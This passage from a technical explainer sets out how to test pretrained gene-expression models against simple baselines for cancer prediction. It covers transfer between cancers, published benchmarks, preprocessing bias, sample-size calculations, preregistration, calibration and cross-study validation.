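- Which data did the developers use to choose the checkpoint, the settings and the cut-off?
- Could the test patients be in the pretraining data, perhaps under another accession number?
- How much does the outcome vary between hospitals, and how accurate is a model that knows only the hospital?
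- How accurate is a model that always gives the commonest answer?
- Do the features with the most weight make biological sense?

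## Comparing the pretrained model with simple models

To find out whether a pretrained network has learned something about tumours that simpler methods miss, a tester needs baselines, which are simpler models trained on the same patients and tested on the same new cohort. If the network reaches an AUC of 0.70 on that cohort, a linear model fitted in a minute on a laptop might reach 0.71.

Baselines also help to interpret a drop in accuracy. If a network's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.70 at a new hospital and a linear model's fell by a similar amount, from 0.80 to 0.66, the likely cause would be something that affects any model, such as noisier samples or patients who are harder to tell apart. If the linear model's AUC stayed at 0.80, the tester would look for a fault in the network or its preprocessing.

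### Which baselines to run

Penalised regression comes first because it is cheap and hard to beat. It gives each gene one weight, w, and picks the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × [α × Σ|w| + (1 − α) × Σw² / 2].

The penalty discourages large weights, and the developer sets its strength, λ, by cross-validation within the training data. With α = 1 (the lasso), most weights become exactly zero, leaving a short list of genes. With α = 0 (ridge or L2 regression), every gene keeps a small weight. Values of α between 0 and 1 give the elastic net.

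A linear model on principal components is the closest simple equivalent to using a frozen embedding. Principal components are weighted sums of gene measurements, ordered by how much of the variation between patients they capture. A cohort of 107 patients has at most 106 of them, however many genes the laboratory measured. Like pretraining, principal component analysis compresses the profiles without using labels, but it needs only the cohort's data. If an embedding learned from millions of outside profiles does no better than the principal components, the outside profiles did not help with the task.

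Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees, each of which applies a series of cut-offs to readings for single genes. They can capture interactions that a linear model misses, such as when one gene matters only if the reading for another is high. But because they rely on cut-offs, they can be less accurate when a second laboratory's readings run higher.

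Another baseline uses only clinical variables, such as age, stage and grade. Yousefi, Amrollahi and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting clinical outcomes from large scale cancer genomic profiles*, trained a deep survival model on clinical, genetic and protein data from patients with gliomas, a group of brain tumours. Its median C-index was 0.82. Two of its five most influential features were age and a diagnosis of glioblastoma, the most aggressive glioma. Without a model trained on the clinical variables alone, we can't tell how much the molecular data contributed to that score.

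A gene signature is a short list of genes meant to predict an outcome, and its baseline is a random list of the same length. Random lists are often associated with outcome in breast cancer, partly because fast-growing tumours tend to have worse outcomes and cell division alters the expression of many genes. The tester can draw 1,000 random lists, fit the same kind of model to each and test them all on the new cohort. If 200 of them do at least as well as the signature, there is little reason to prefer its genes, though it may still predict outcomes usefully.

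Drug-response models need a further baseline, each drug's average response.

A badly built baseline can make a network look better than it is. Wang and colleagues describe one such problem with a linear model limited to the 2,000 most variable genes. If the developer standardises each cohort before selecting the genes, every gene has the same variance, so the selection is effectively arbitrary.

### How expression models learn before they see a label

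Most expression foundation models learn by filling gaps. The developer hides some of a profile's values, and the network predicts them from the rest. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

Σ (x_g − x̂_g)²,

or a similar error, summed over the hidden genes g, where x_g is the true value and x̂_g the prediction. A network can do this well only by learning which genes rise and fall together. scGPT and scFoundation predict hidden expression levels in single cells. Geneformer works with ranks. It orders each cell's genes by how highly the cell expresses them compared with their usual level, then predicts which gene belongs at a hidden position. Multiplying all of a cell's readings by the same number leaves the order unchanged. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*, Geneformer's training collection held over 30 million cells.

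Those cells differ from clinical samples in two ways. First, single-cell sequencing typically detects about 3,000 genes per cell, whereas bulk sequencing detects about 16,000 per sample. Because of this difference, Kang, Fan and colleagues pretrained BulkFormer, a model with 150 million parameters, on over 500,000 bulk profiles (*A large-scale foundation model for bulk transcriptomes*). They report that it beat single-cell models on all six of their tasks, including prognosis and drug response. Second, scGPT and Geneformer learned from non-malignant cells, as the conference abstract *Diagnosing Single-Cell Foundation Model Failures on Adult and Pediatric Glioma* points out, so every tumour differs from their pretraining data even without a change of hospital.

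Gap-filling can also miss differences that matter for clinical prediction. The error falls fastest when the network captures whatever varies most between profiles, usually the tissue, cell type or laboratory. A difference in 30 genes between patients who will relapse and those who won't barely affects the total error, so training does little to preserve it.

Tabular in-context models train on whole prediction problems instead, so the error that training reduces comes from wrong labels rather than wrong gene values.

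### GeneICL and its invented cohorts

Bohl, Theus and colleagues (2026), in *GeneICL*, built an in-context model for bulk expression data and compared it with both kinds of foundation model and with tuned conventional methods. Real labelled cohorts are too few to train such a model, so they manufactured them:

1. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a profile to a short code and rebuilds it, on 547,829 public RNA-sequencing profiles. They first removed every profile that appeared in their test tasks.
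2. They drew random codes and decoded them into invented patients, whose genes correlate much as real ones do.
3. They calculated the principal components of each invented cohort, picked a few and fed them to a small network with random weights. Its output, cut at a random point, gave two classes. With noise added, it gave a continuous outcome.
4. GeneICL read some of the invented patients with their labels and predicted the labels of the rest, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the errors.

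The labels have no biological meaning. GeneICL learns a general procedure for making a prediction from a hundred labelled profiles. For a real cohort, it converts the profiles to principal components, calculated from the labelled patients only, and keeps enough to explain 90% of the variance. It has 4.2 million parameters and runs on a laptop.

Survival needs an extra step, because some patients are still alive when follow-up ends. Bohl and colleagues turn each patient's record into a single number,

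r = δ − H(t),

where δ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. H(t) adds up, for every death until the end of that patient's record, one divided by the number of patients still being followed. For three patients who die after 6, 14 and 30 months, H is 1/3, then 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83, then 1.83. Their values of r are 0.67, 0.17 and −0.83, so an earlier death gives a higher number. Patients who were alive at last contact get zero or less, and the longer they have survived, the lower the number. GeneICL predicts r as it would any other continuous outcome.

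The benchmark has 80 tasks: 27 classification, 25 regression (mostly drug sensitivity) and 28 cancer survival. Some of the classification tasks concern diseases other than cancer. The median classification task had 144 samples. This table gives results for some of the 19 models in the classification and regression comparison. The last column is each model's average rank over all tasks and six measures, so lower is better.

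| Model | Type | AUC, classification | Rank correlation, regression | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneICL (several predictions averaged) | In-context, expression | 0.742 | 0.537 | 4.64 |
| Elastic net | Penalised regression | 0.735 | 0.516 | 5.41 |
| TabFM | In-context, general tables | 0.721 | 0.535 | 5.65 |
| TabPFN-3 | In-context, general tables | 0.726 | 0.508 | 7.45 |
| CatBoost | Tree ensemble | 0.705 | 0.460 | 10.74 |
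| BulkFormer | Gap-filling, bulk | 0.683 | 0.442 | 11.86 |
| scFoundation | Gap-filling, single-cell | 0.669 | 0.426 | 12.35 |
| Random forest | Tree ensemble | 0.690 | 0.444 | 12.73 |
| scGPT | Gap-filling, single-cell | 0.613 | 0.363 | 15.31 |

The elastic net beat BulkFormer by 0.05 in AUC and scGPT by 0.12. Bohl and colleagues tuned the conventional models for each training set but ran the foundation models with fixed settings, which may explain part of the gap. GeneICL beat the elastic net by only 0.007, and the elastic net did better on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class (0.621 against 0.592).

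Realistic gene correlations made little difference to classification but more to regression. When Bohl and colleagues replaced the simulated patients with generic synthetic tables, the AUC of the basic GeneICL model fell from 0.741 to 0.737, and the share of variance it explained in the regression tasks fell from 0.271 to 0.238. In classification, then, the expression data accounted for almost none of the model's advantage over gap-filling models. That advantage most likely came from training on prediction itself and from using principal components.

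Each of the 80 tasks tested models within a single cohort. Wang and colleagues tested across cohorts, where PRTS, their much larger in-context model, matched ridge regression.

### Transfer from one cancer to another

Before foundation models, researchers hoped that data from patients with common cancers could make up for the shortage of labels in other cancers. Yousefi and colleagues tried this in 2017 with breast cancer. About 90% of their patients with the disease had no recorded death, so a test set of 200 would contain only about 20 deaths. They added patients with ovarian cancer to the training data, then patients with uterine cancer as well, and measured the C-index on held-out breast cancer patients over 20 random splits.

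| Training data | Deep model, mixed clinical and molecular data | Elastic net, expression only |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.588 | 0.664 |
| Breast and ovarian | 0.643 | 0.599 |
| Breast, ovarian and uterine | 0.710 | 0.593 |

On expression data, the elastic net showed negative transfer, meaning that the source data made its predictions for the target worse. It has to use one set of linear weights for all three cancers, and no one had adjusted the data for differences between them. A deep network can in principle learn different rules for different cancers, but on expression data alone its gain from adding both extra cancers was only 3.5% and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.17). On the mixed data, the elastic net improved about as much as the deep model did. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models improved more on the mixed data because that dataset covered fewer patients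 to begin with.

Hanczar, Bourgeais and Zehraoui (2022) ran a far larger study, *Assessment of deep learning and transfer learning for cancer prediction*, with about 93,000 networks. Most of their tasks involved distinguishing cancerous from non-cancerous samples. They pretrained a network on one group, fine-tuned it on n labelled samples from another, and compared it with the same network trained only on those n samples.

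Transfer learning gave the clearest gains between cell lines and patients. Without fine-tuning, a network trained on cell lines was 99% accurate on other cell lines and 66% accurate on patients. Fine-tuning on 25 patient samples raised its accuracy on patients to 74%, compared with 65% for a network trained only on those samples. This advantage disappeared at about 200 patient samples. When transferring from patients to cell lines, it lasted until about 400 samples. Freezing the early layers made the results worse, and with several layers frozen, transfer sometimes lowered accuracy.

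Pretraining on all the other cancers gave mixed results:

- It helped at small n in leukaemia and in breast, liver, lung and ovarian cancer in the microarray data, and in five of the eight TCGA cancers.
- It made no difference for kidney, brain and colon cancer in the microarray data, or for the other three TCGA cancers.
- It lowered accuracy for bone marrow and skin cancer.
- In three of the cancers that benefited at small n, it lowered accuracy slightly, by less than two percentage points, once more labels were available.

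Pretraining on just one other cancer rarely helped. Pretraining without labels did not help for any tissue, and it worsened performance in about half the TCGA cancers when labels were scarce. Hanczar and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reporting a benefit either did not compare against a network without pretraining or tuned their networks poorly. Their own unlabelled collections held at most 10,000 profiles, so the result does not rule out a benefit from collections 50 times larger.

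The gains from transfer also depend on a weak comparison. On the pooled cancers, networks trained on fewer than 300 samples were less accurate than conventional methods such as the lasso and random forests. With 25 patients, the untransferred network reached 65% accuracy, about what a model would get by always choosing the more common class. Transfer therefore improved a network that had learned nothing, which is useful, but a tester would still want to know how accurate penalised regression was on the same 25 patients.

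Later experiments suggest that success depends partly on similarity between cancers. In *Evaluating the Generalization of Neural Network-Based Pan-Cancer Classification Models*, Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza trained networks to separate tumours from normal tissue in 16 TCGA cancers. A pooled network, trained on all 16, matched or beat the single-cancer network in 15 of them. The largest gain was in oesophageal cancer, which had only 11 normal samples. When the target cancer was left out of training, the pooled network still beat the single-cancer one for colon and rectal cancer, which are closely related, so the training data always included one of the two. It did clearly worse for liver and prostate cancer. Similarity does not fully explain these results, because the pooled network also did better for bladder cancer and head and neck cancer, which had no obvious relative among the rest.

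Telling tumours from normal tissue is easy, and most methods that Hanczar and colleagues tried reached 98% or more in TCGA. There is much less evidence on predicting survival. For now, transfer between cancers is worth trying when there are fewer than about 200 labels and the source cancer is related, provided that researchers also run the model without transfer.

### Recent benchmarks of pretrained models

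Single-cell models can carry useful information over to bulk tumours. In *Benchmarking gene expression foundation models on bulk RNA-Seq data*, an abstract from LG AI Research, Kim and Lee (2026) used seven pretrained models to embed TCGA samples and fitted linear classifiers to the frozen embeddings. In predicting mutations in six genes across all cancers, the single-cell models CellFM and scFoundation had AUCs of 0.870 and 0.858, ahead of BulkFormer at 0.827. CellFM and scFoundation also led within individual cancers, so their advantage did not come only from recognising the organ. For survival, the abstract gives C-indices of 0.672 for scFoundation and 0.839 for BulkFormer but calls them comparable, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Kim and Lee compared the pretrained models only with each other, so their results do not show whether any of them beats a regression fitted directly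 to gene expression values.

*Empirical Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Models for Predicting Cancer Outcomes* (Elmarakeby, Roman and colleagues, 2025) compared nine single-cell models with three baselines on six cancer tasks, with and without fine-tuning. The pretrained models were very good at identifying the types of cell in and around a tumour, but they had little advantage over the baselines in predicting patients' clinical and biological outcomes. One of those baselines simply selected the 4,096 most variable genes.

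Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, ran thirteen single-cell models and classical baselines on more than fifty datasets. The pretrained embeddings had a clear advantage when labels were few, according to the newsletter *Weekly reads 12/1/25*, while principal components were often as good or better when the models ran without adaptation. Developers promise this advantage with few labels, and it fits what Hanczar and colleagues saw below 200 samples. It would matter most for rare cancers, but most single-cell benchmarks label cells rather than patients, and one patient can supply thousands of cells.

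The effect of adaptation varies by model and dataset. Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, grouped cells by their embeddings and scored how well the groups matched expert labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. On dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, brief further pretraining on the target data raised scGPT-spatial's score from 0.47 to 0.68 but lowered Nicheformer's from 0.21 to 0.14. On a breast cancer sample, the same pretraining lowered scGPT-spatial's score from 0.28 to 0.17.

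*Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) found that careful normalisation followed by linear methods beat foundation models on cell types and organisms absent from the training data. Wenteler et al. (2025), in *PertEval-scFM*, used foundation-model embeddings to predict how cells respond when researchers alter them, and saw little improvement over simple baselines, particularly when the test data differed from the training data. Neither result concerns patients, but both weaken the argument that pretraining is most useful under dataset shift, where a simple model has no outside data to draw on.

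### Whether simpler models hold up better

Simple models often match complex ones, but they do not necessarily lose less accuracy on new data. They might, because a model with ten genes has fewer chances to pick up a laboratory's quirks than one with a thousand. Crawford and Greene (2024), in *Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection*, tested this idea by predicting mutations in about 70 cancer genes from expression data. They trained models on TCGA tumours and tested them on cell lines, then did the reverse.

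Crawford and Greene fitted lasso models for each gene, with penalties from very weak to very strong, and selected two using held-out samples from the training source. The "best" model had the highest average accuracy. The "smallest good" model had the strongest penalty among those within one standard error of the best, a common rule for choosing a simpler model. The best models typically used about 100 genes and the smallest good ones about 10. They repeated the comparison with neural networks of different widths, and with lasso models tested on a cancer type left out of training.

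| Test | Best model more accurate | Smallest good model more accurate | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours to cell lines, lasso | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Cell lines to tumours, lasso | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| Left-out cancer type, lasso | 135 | 130 | 26 |
| Tumours to cell lines, neural network | 28 | 21 | 22 |

The larger model did better slightly more often in every row, but none of the three lasso comparisons was close to statistical significance. Very small networks, with one or two units in the first layer, did poorly on new data, and accuracy levelled off at between 10 and 50 units. Even for the same gene, the better model varied between datasets. For *PIK3CA* mutations, the smaller model did better on cell lines and the larger one on rectal cancer. For *NF1*, the larger model did better on cell lines and the smaller one on uterine cancer.

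The choice of source and target mattered more than model size. Models trained on tumours were about as accurate on cell lines as on held-out tumours for most genes, whereas models trained on cell lines usually did worse on tumours. Crawford and Greene suggest this may be partly because there are fewer cell lines and because cell lines are an imperfect model of human cancer. Among the left-out cancers, testicular cancer and sarcoma were especially hard, perhaps because neither is a carcinoma, as most TCGA cancers are.

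Crawford and Greene recommend choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy when models can't be tested directly on new data. That advice depends on held-out data being free of the leakage and hospital signatures that can inflate a score. They also based it on models trained from scratch on one source, and did not compare a ten-gene signature with a pretrained network of 100 million parameters. A short gene list may still be the better choice for a clinic because it costs less to measure and is easier to interpret.

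## Designing a test on an independent cohort

Crawford and Greene's advice is for developers who cannot test on new data. With a second cohort, a tester can measure accuracy on new patients directly, although a poorly designed test can mislead as badly as a poor split. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation an important but often neglected part of prediction research. The order of work matters, because each step removes a choice that the tester could otherwise make after seeing the results:

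1. State which patients the model is for and which decision it should inform.
2. Choose cohorts that match this use and have enough patients.
3. Freeze the weights, the preprocessing and the decision threshold.
4. Register the analysis.
5. Run the test once.
6. Report the result for every cohort, including the bad ones.

### The intended use and the cohorts

A statement of intended use should name the patients, the sample, the assay, the outcome and the decision. For instance, a model might use RNA sequencing of the surgical specimen to estimate a woman's risk of metastasis within five years of an operation for oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer, to help her decide whether to have chemotherapy. This intended use rules out many cohorts. If every patient in a cohort had chemotherapy, the data cannot show what would have happened without it. If researchers picked 50 patients who relapsed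 and 50 who did not, they set the relapse rate, so the cohort cannot be used to check predicted probabilities.

Public cohorts seldom fit this description well. *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms* (Bernau, Riester and colleagues, 2014) used eight microarray cohorts of women with this type of breast cancer. According to Bernau's thesis, only one of the eight was population-based. Four consisted of patients who had received neither hormone therapy nor chemotherapy after surgery, and only four had recruitment dates. The cohorts had between 57 and 507 eligible patients each. Two also shared some samples, which the researchers had to remove.

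### Freezing the preprocessing

Freezing the weights only takes a copy of a file. Preprocessing is harder to freeze, because many genomic pipelines recalculate part of it from whatever data they receive. A common step is to standardise each gene,

z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the patient's reading, m the gene's average and s its standard deviation. If m and s come from the new cohort, this step causes the test-set bias described earlier. A reading of 6 is above average in a batch that averages 5 and below average in a batch that averages 7. A patient who arrives alone is their own average, so x − m is zero for every gene and all such patients look identical to the model.

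A test that standardises the new cohort over its own samples measures the model's accuracy on whole batches. It may overstate that accuracy, because subtracting the cohort's average also removes much of the new laboratory's batch effect. The result is relevant to a laboratory that will always process large batches with a similar mix of patients, but it does not show how accurate the model is for a single patient whose biopsy is processed alone.

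Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, showed that a patient's predicted subtype can depend on which other patients' data are normalised with theirs. They tested PAM50, a 50-gene signature that assigns breast cancers to five subtypes. They first normalised data from 198 patients together and recorded each patient's subtype. When they normalised the same patients' data in small groups, many subtypes changed. They also drew groups of 40 with different proportions of oestrogen-receptor-negative tumours. Agreement with the original subtypes fell as the proportion moved away from the full cohort's 32%.

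Preprocessing can also change predictions of relapse. In *Microarray Based Diagnosis Profits from Better Documentation of Gene Expression Signatures*, Kostka and Spang (2008) describe a signature that classified a breast cancer patient as relapse-free when they preprocessed her profile with the rest of the study, but predicted a relapse when they preprocessed it separately with the same protocol. Across eight clinical studies, the median rate of disagreement between the two approaches was 18%, and the highest was 30%. The samples treated as external came from the same studies as the training samples, so differences between hospitals did not cause the disagreement.

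Kostka and Spang reduced the median disagreement to 1% by storing the numbers that the preprocessing had calculated from the original data. In quantile normalisation, for example, the stored numbers are a sorted list of average readings. The lowest reading in a new sample is replaced by the lowest value on the list, the second lowest by the second, and so on, without using data from any other new patient. Simple standardisation can similarly reuse m and s from the source. The new laboratory's batch effect then stays in the data and may lower accuracy, but the test shows the accuracy to expect for a patient whose sample is processed alone.

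Using ranks within a sample avoids the problem altogether. Patil and colleagues built a replacement for PAM50 from five pairs of genes, using only which gene in each pair had the higher reading. They evaluated it on 6,297 patients from 28 datasets and 15 microarray platforms, and its predictions and separation of patients by survival were comparable to PAM50's. *Molecular subtyping for clinically defined breast cancer subgroups* describes a partial remedy for cohorts with an unusual mix of patients. For each gene, the method finds the percentile at which the whole training cohort's median falls among training patients in the matching clinical subgroup. If that is the 80th percentile, the method centres the new cohort on its own 80th-percentile reading. This suits a cohort made up entirely of, say, receptor-negative tumours, where centring on the cohort's own median would subtract the feature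 the patients share. The method still needs a batch of patients, so it does not work for a single new patient.

The normalisation method also has to stay the same. *Validation of In Vitro Trained Transcriptomic Radiosensitivity Signatures in Clinical Cohorts* compared a score for tumours' sensitivity to radiation under three normalisation methods on the same clinical data. The average differences between methods were at most 0.06, but these averages hide most of the disagreement in individual patients' scores, for which the 95% limits of agreement were as wide as −0.26 to 0.14.

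The decision threshold is also part of the frozen model. Choosing the threshold that works best on the new cohort fits a parameter to the test data. For an in-context model, the labelled samples it is given also need to be frozen, because changing them changes the predictions, just as changing the weights would.

### How many patients

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the approximate standard error of an AUC from the AUC (A), the number of positive cases (n₁), and the number of negative cases (n₀).

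SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) is the estimated chance that two random positive cases both rank above one random negative case. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) is the estimated chance that one random positive case ranks above two random negative cases. These terms are needed because the n₁n₀ positive-negative pairs share patients, so one badly misranked patient puts many pairs in the wrong order.

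Take a cohort with 30 positive and 70 negative cases and an AUC of 0.85. Then A² = 0.7225, Q₁ = 0.7391 and Q₂ = 0.7811, so

SE² = [0.1275 + 29 × 0.0166 + 69 × 0.0586] / 2,100 = 0.0022,

and the standard error is about 0.047. The 95% interval is 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or about 0.76 to 0.94. If the developers had reported 0.92 on internal data, this test would be compatible with no loss at all and also with a loss of 0.16. Many published tests in cancer genomics are about this size.

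Adding only negative cases hardly reduces the standard error, which is still 0.044 with 30 positive and 700 negative cases. With 100 of each, it falls to 0.028, which gives an interval of 0.80 to 0.90.

A hundred of each is also the traditional minimum. *External validation of clinical prediction models* traces the rule to the statistician Ewout Steyerberg, who preferred more than 250 of each for detecting small but important differences. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They concluded that validation requires at least 100 events (outcomes of interest, such as relapses), and ideally 200 or more.

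In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) regard such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions spread. They recommend deciding how narrow each confidence interval needs to be, then calculating the number of patients required. Their example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, with an expected AUC of 0.77 and an event rate of 43%. An interval 0.1 wide for the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, requires 347 patients. The calibration slope, which measures whether the predictions are too extreme, requires 949 patients, 408 of them with events, so a study large enough to estimate the AUC can be far too small to check the predicted probabilities.

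They also simulated 100 tests of that model with 100 patients each, assuming its probabilities were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated event rate ranged from about 0 to 30% across the samples. Among those with a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A tester with one such sample could easily mistake a perfectly calibrated model for a badly calibrated one, or the reverse.

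A validation study fits no weights, so the model's complexity does not affect how many patients the study needs, as *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* points out. A network with 100 million parameters needs no more test patients than a ten-gene score with the same distribution of predictions.

Genomic testers usually have to use an existing cohort of fixed size. Riley and colleagues suggest that, before paying for the data, testers use that size to calculate how wide the confidence intervals will be. If the expected interval is 0.76 to 0.94, the tester can look for a second cohort or ask a more modest question. Comparing a network with its baseline requires a separate interval for the difference between their AUCs, which the tester can get by resampling the patients many times and recalculating both AUCs each time.

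### Registering the analysis and running it once

A registration is a dated document, public or at least deposited with someone else, that fixes the analysis before the tester sees any results. It should specify the main measure of accuracy, the baselines, and the rules for excluding patients and handling missing genes. It should also state what result would count as success, which is easy to omit but probably the most useful item.

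Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, ran a test of this kind on three expression foundation models: Geneformer, scGPT and Universal Cell Embeddings (UCE). The data came from cell lines rather than patients, in experiments that reduced the activity of one gene at a time in RPE1 (retinal) and K562 (leukaemia) cells. The task was to predict how strongly each intervention had changed the cells' overall expression.

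The researchers fixed the labels, the data splits, five random seeds for training and the criteria for success. They stored digital fingerprints of the main label and split files so that they could detect any later change. They kept all the data for each target gene in the same part of the split. They trained a small network on each frozen embedding and on each of three comparators: the expression changes themselves, random numbers of the same dimension, and the embeddings shuffled between rows. To count as a strong result, a model had to beat the expression baseline by at least 0.02 in R², the share of variance explained, both on average and in at least four of the five runs. It also had to beat the random numbers by 0.05 on the same terms.

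| Cells | Model | R² | Difference from expression baseline | Runs at least 0.02 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPE1 | Geneformer | 0.836 | +0.005 | 1 of 5 |
| RPE1 | scGPT | 0.816 | −0.019 | 1 of 5 |
| RPE1 | UCE | 0.829 | −0.005 | 1 of 5 |
| K562 | Geneformer | 0.794 | +0.029 | 3 of 5 |
| K562 | scGPT | 0.739 | −0.022 | 0 of 5 |
| K562 | UCE | 0.682 | −0.079 | 0 of 5 |

All three models easily beat the random and shuffled inputs, but none met the standard for a strong result. Geneformer's result on K562 shows why registering the criterion in advance was useful. The 95% interval for its gain was 0.017 to 0.044, entirely above zero, so a researcher who chose the criterion afterwards could have reported a success, but three runs out of five were not enough under the registered rule.

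The protocol has weaknesses that a clinical tester should avoid. Only the Geneformer test was preregistered, although the other two reused its rules unchanged. All three models were classed as "partial replication", including UCE, which did clearly worse than the baseline on K562, so the category is a poor guide to whether a model is worth using. The cells were new to the small networks, but the foundation models' pretraining data may have included them. The researchers also trained and tested within each dataset, which is much easier than testing on patients from a new hospital.

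Before the final test, they ran the whole pipeline on the validation data. The final run reproduced those figures almost to the last decimal place, which is good evidence that nothing had changed in between. A hospital can run a similar check by first reproducing the developers' predictions on a few source patients. For scGPT and UCE, they had saved summary scores but not individual predictions, so they could not calculate confidence intervals without reopening the test data. Their rule forbade that, and they left the intervals out. To avoid this problem, a tester should save every patient's prediction the first time.

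If a real bug turns up after the test, such as mismatched gene names, the tester should fix it and publish both results.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

Ranking can survive a move to a new hospital when calibration does not. Two numbers describe the calibration error. The tester fits

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln[p / (1 − p)]. The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is typical of an overfitted model. The intercept, a, which testers usually estimate with b held at 1, should be 0. A negative intercept means that the predicted risks are too high overall.

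In this invented example, a model sorts 300 patients at each of three hospitals into three equal groups, with predicted relapse risks of 20%, 50% and 80%. The doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 40%.

| | Source hospital | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapses among the 100 patients at 20% | 20 | 6 | 33 |
| Relapses among the 100 patients at 50% | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Relapses among the 100 patients at 80% | 80 | 50 | 67 |
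| AUC | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of treated patients who would relapse | 65% | 35% | 59% |

The odds of relapse at hospital B are about a quarter of what the model predicts in every group, perhaps because surgery or later treatment is better there. The order of the groups is the same, so the AUC barely changes. But the model predicts 150 relapses and only 76 occur, and 130 patients who would not have relapsed now meet the threshold for treatment, compared with 70 at the source. Reporting only the AUC would make this look like a successful validation.

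Hospital C has the opposite pattern. The total number of relapses is exactly as predicted, so checking the average risk would not reveal a problem. But the genes are less predictive of relapse there, as reflected in the slope of 0.5 and the lower AUC. Recalibration with local outcomes could correct the probabilities at either hospital, but it would not restore the model's lost ability to rank patients by risk at C.

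### Why one successful cohort is weak evidence

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far calibration depends on the choice of test cohort. The patients had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The models predicted whether the cancer would recur within five years, using clinical variables such as the number and size of the metastases but no genomic data. The researchers trained models at each hospital, tested them at the others, and recorded the average gap between predicted and observed risk. They analysed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy, with five hospitals in each analysis.

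The models trained on surgery-only patients at Johns Hopkins had an average gap below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. The gap was larger in Graz because 62% of patients there were alive without a recurrence five years after surgery, compared with 22% at Johns Hopkins, 25% in Rotterdam and 24% in Yokohama. Researchers who tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have had two successful external validations on two continents, and would not have discovered that the models were badly wrong in Graz.

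Across all pairs of hospitals, calibration worsened as the cohorts grew less alike, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. These correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because the measure of dissimilarity included the outcome as well as the patients' characteristics. A cohort with a very different recurrence rate would therefore count as dissimilar, and the model would also tend to be badly calibrated on it. The 20 pairs in each analysis also reuse the same five cohorts, which makes the p-values too small. The finding still matters in practice, because a tester rarely knows in advance whether a convenient cohort resembles the source.

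The difference in five-year recurrence between two hospitals is a simpler measure and predicted calibration about as well, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74. A hospital that knows its own recurrence rate can therefore roughly forecast calibration before running any model. Testers can also use this difference to pick at least one cohort within the intended use whose outcomes differ clearly from the source's.

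A model that is well calibrated in a similar cohort may still be of little use for treatment decisions. Models trained in Graz were well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, another low-risk hospital, but gave nearly everyone there a risk between about 20% and 45%. Decisions based on those predictions were hardly better than treating every patient.

### Cross-study validation

A developer with several cohorts can use leave-one-cohort-out testing, which means training on all the cohorts but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this until each cohort has been left out once. Each time, the developer must redo gene selection, tuning and any other step that uses the labels. For a pretrained model, the pretraining data should also exclude the left-out cohort, which may be impractical if it means repeating the pretraining for every cohort.

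Bernau and colleagues instead trained on one cohort at a time and tested on each of the other seven. This gives a matrix for each algorithm, with training cohorts in the rows and test cohorts in the columns. The diagonal holds cross-validation results within each cohort, and the other 56 cells hold results on new cohorts. Researchers have built similar matrices for drug screens. Training on all cohorts but one is closer to practice, since a developer would normally use all the available data, but the matrix makes unusual cohorts easier to spot.

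Two of the eight cohorts, from San Francisco and Memorial Sloan Kettering, gave a C-index of about 0.5, no better than chance, both when models trained on them were tested on other cohorts and when models trained on other cohorts were tested on them. Bernau notes that both cohorts were small and had larger tumours or more patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, but could not establish the cause. Cross-validation would not have exposed the problem, since it gave two of the six algorithms fairly good scores at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

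Even without those two cohorts, the C-index was about 0.06 higher in cross-validation than in testing across cohorts. That is a large difference for a C-index. For example, if half the patients are at high risk, a model identifies them perfectly, and they develop metastases at 2.7 times the rate of the others, the C-index is about 0.62. The ratio would have to double to 5.4 to raise the C-index to 0.68.

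Correct cross-validation served its intended purpose of estimating accuracy on new patients from the same cohort, which it slightly underestimated in simulations. It predicted accuracy on other cohorts poorly. For one algorithm, ridge regression, a cohort's cross-validated score correlated at only about 0.2 with its models' accuracy on other cohorts. Cross-validation also favoured some algorithms. CoxBoost, a boosting method, ranked two places higher in simulated cross-validation than in simulated tests across cohorts, which suggests that it adapts more closely to the peculiarities of one dataset.

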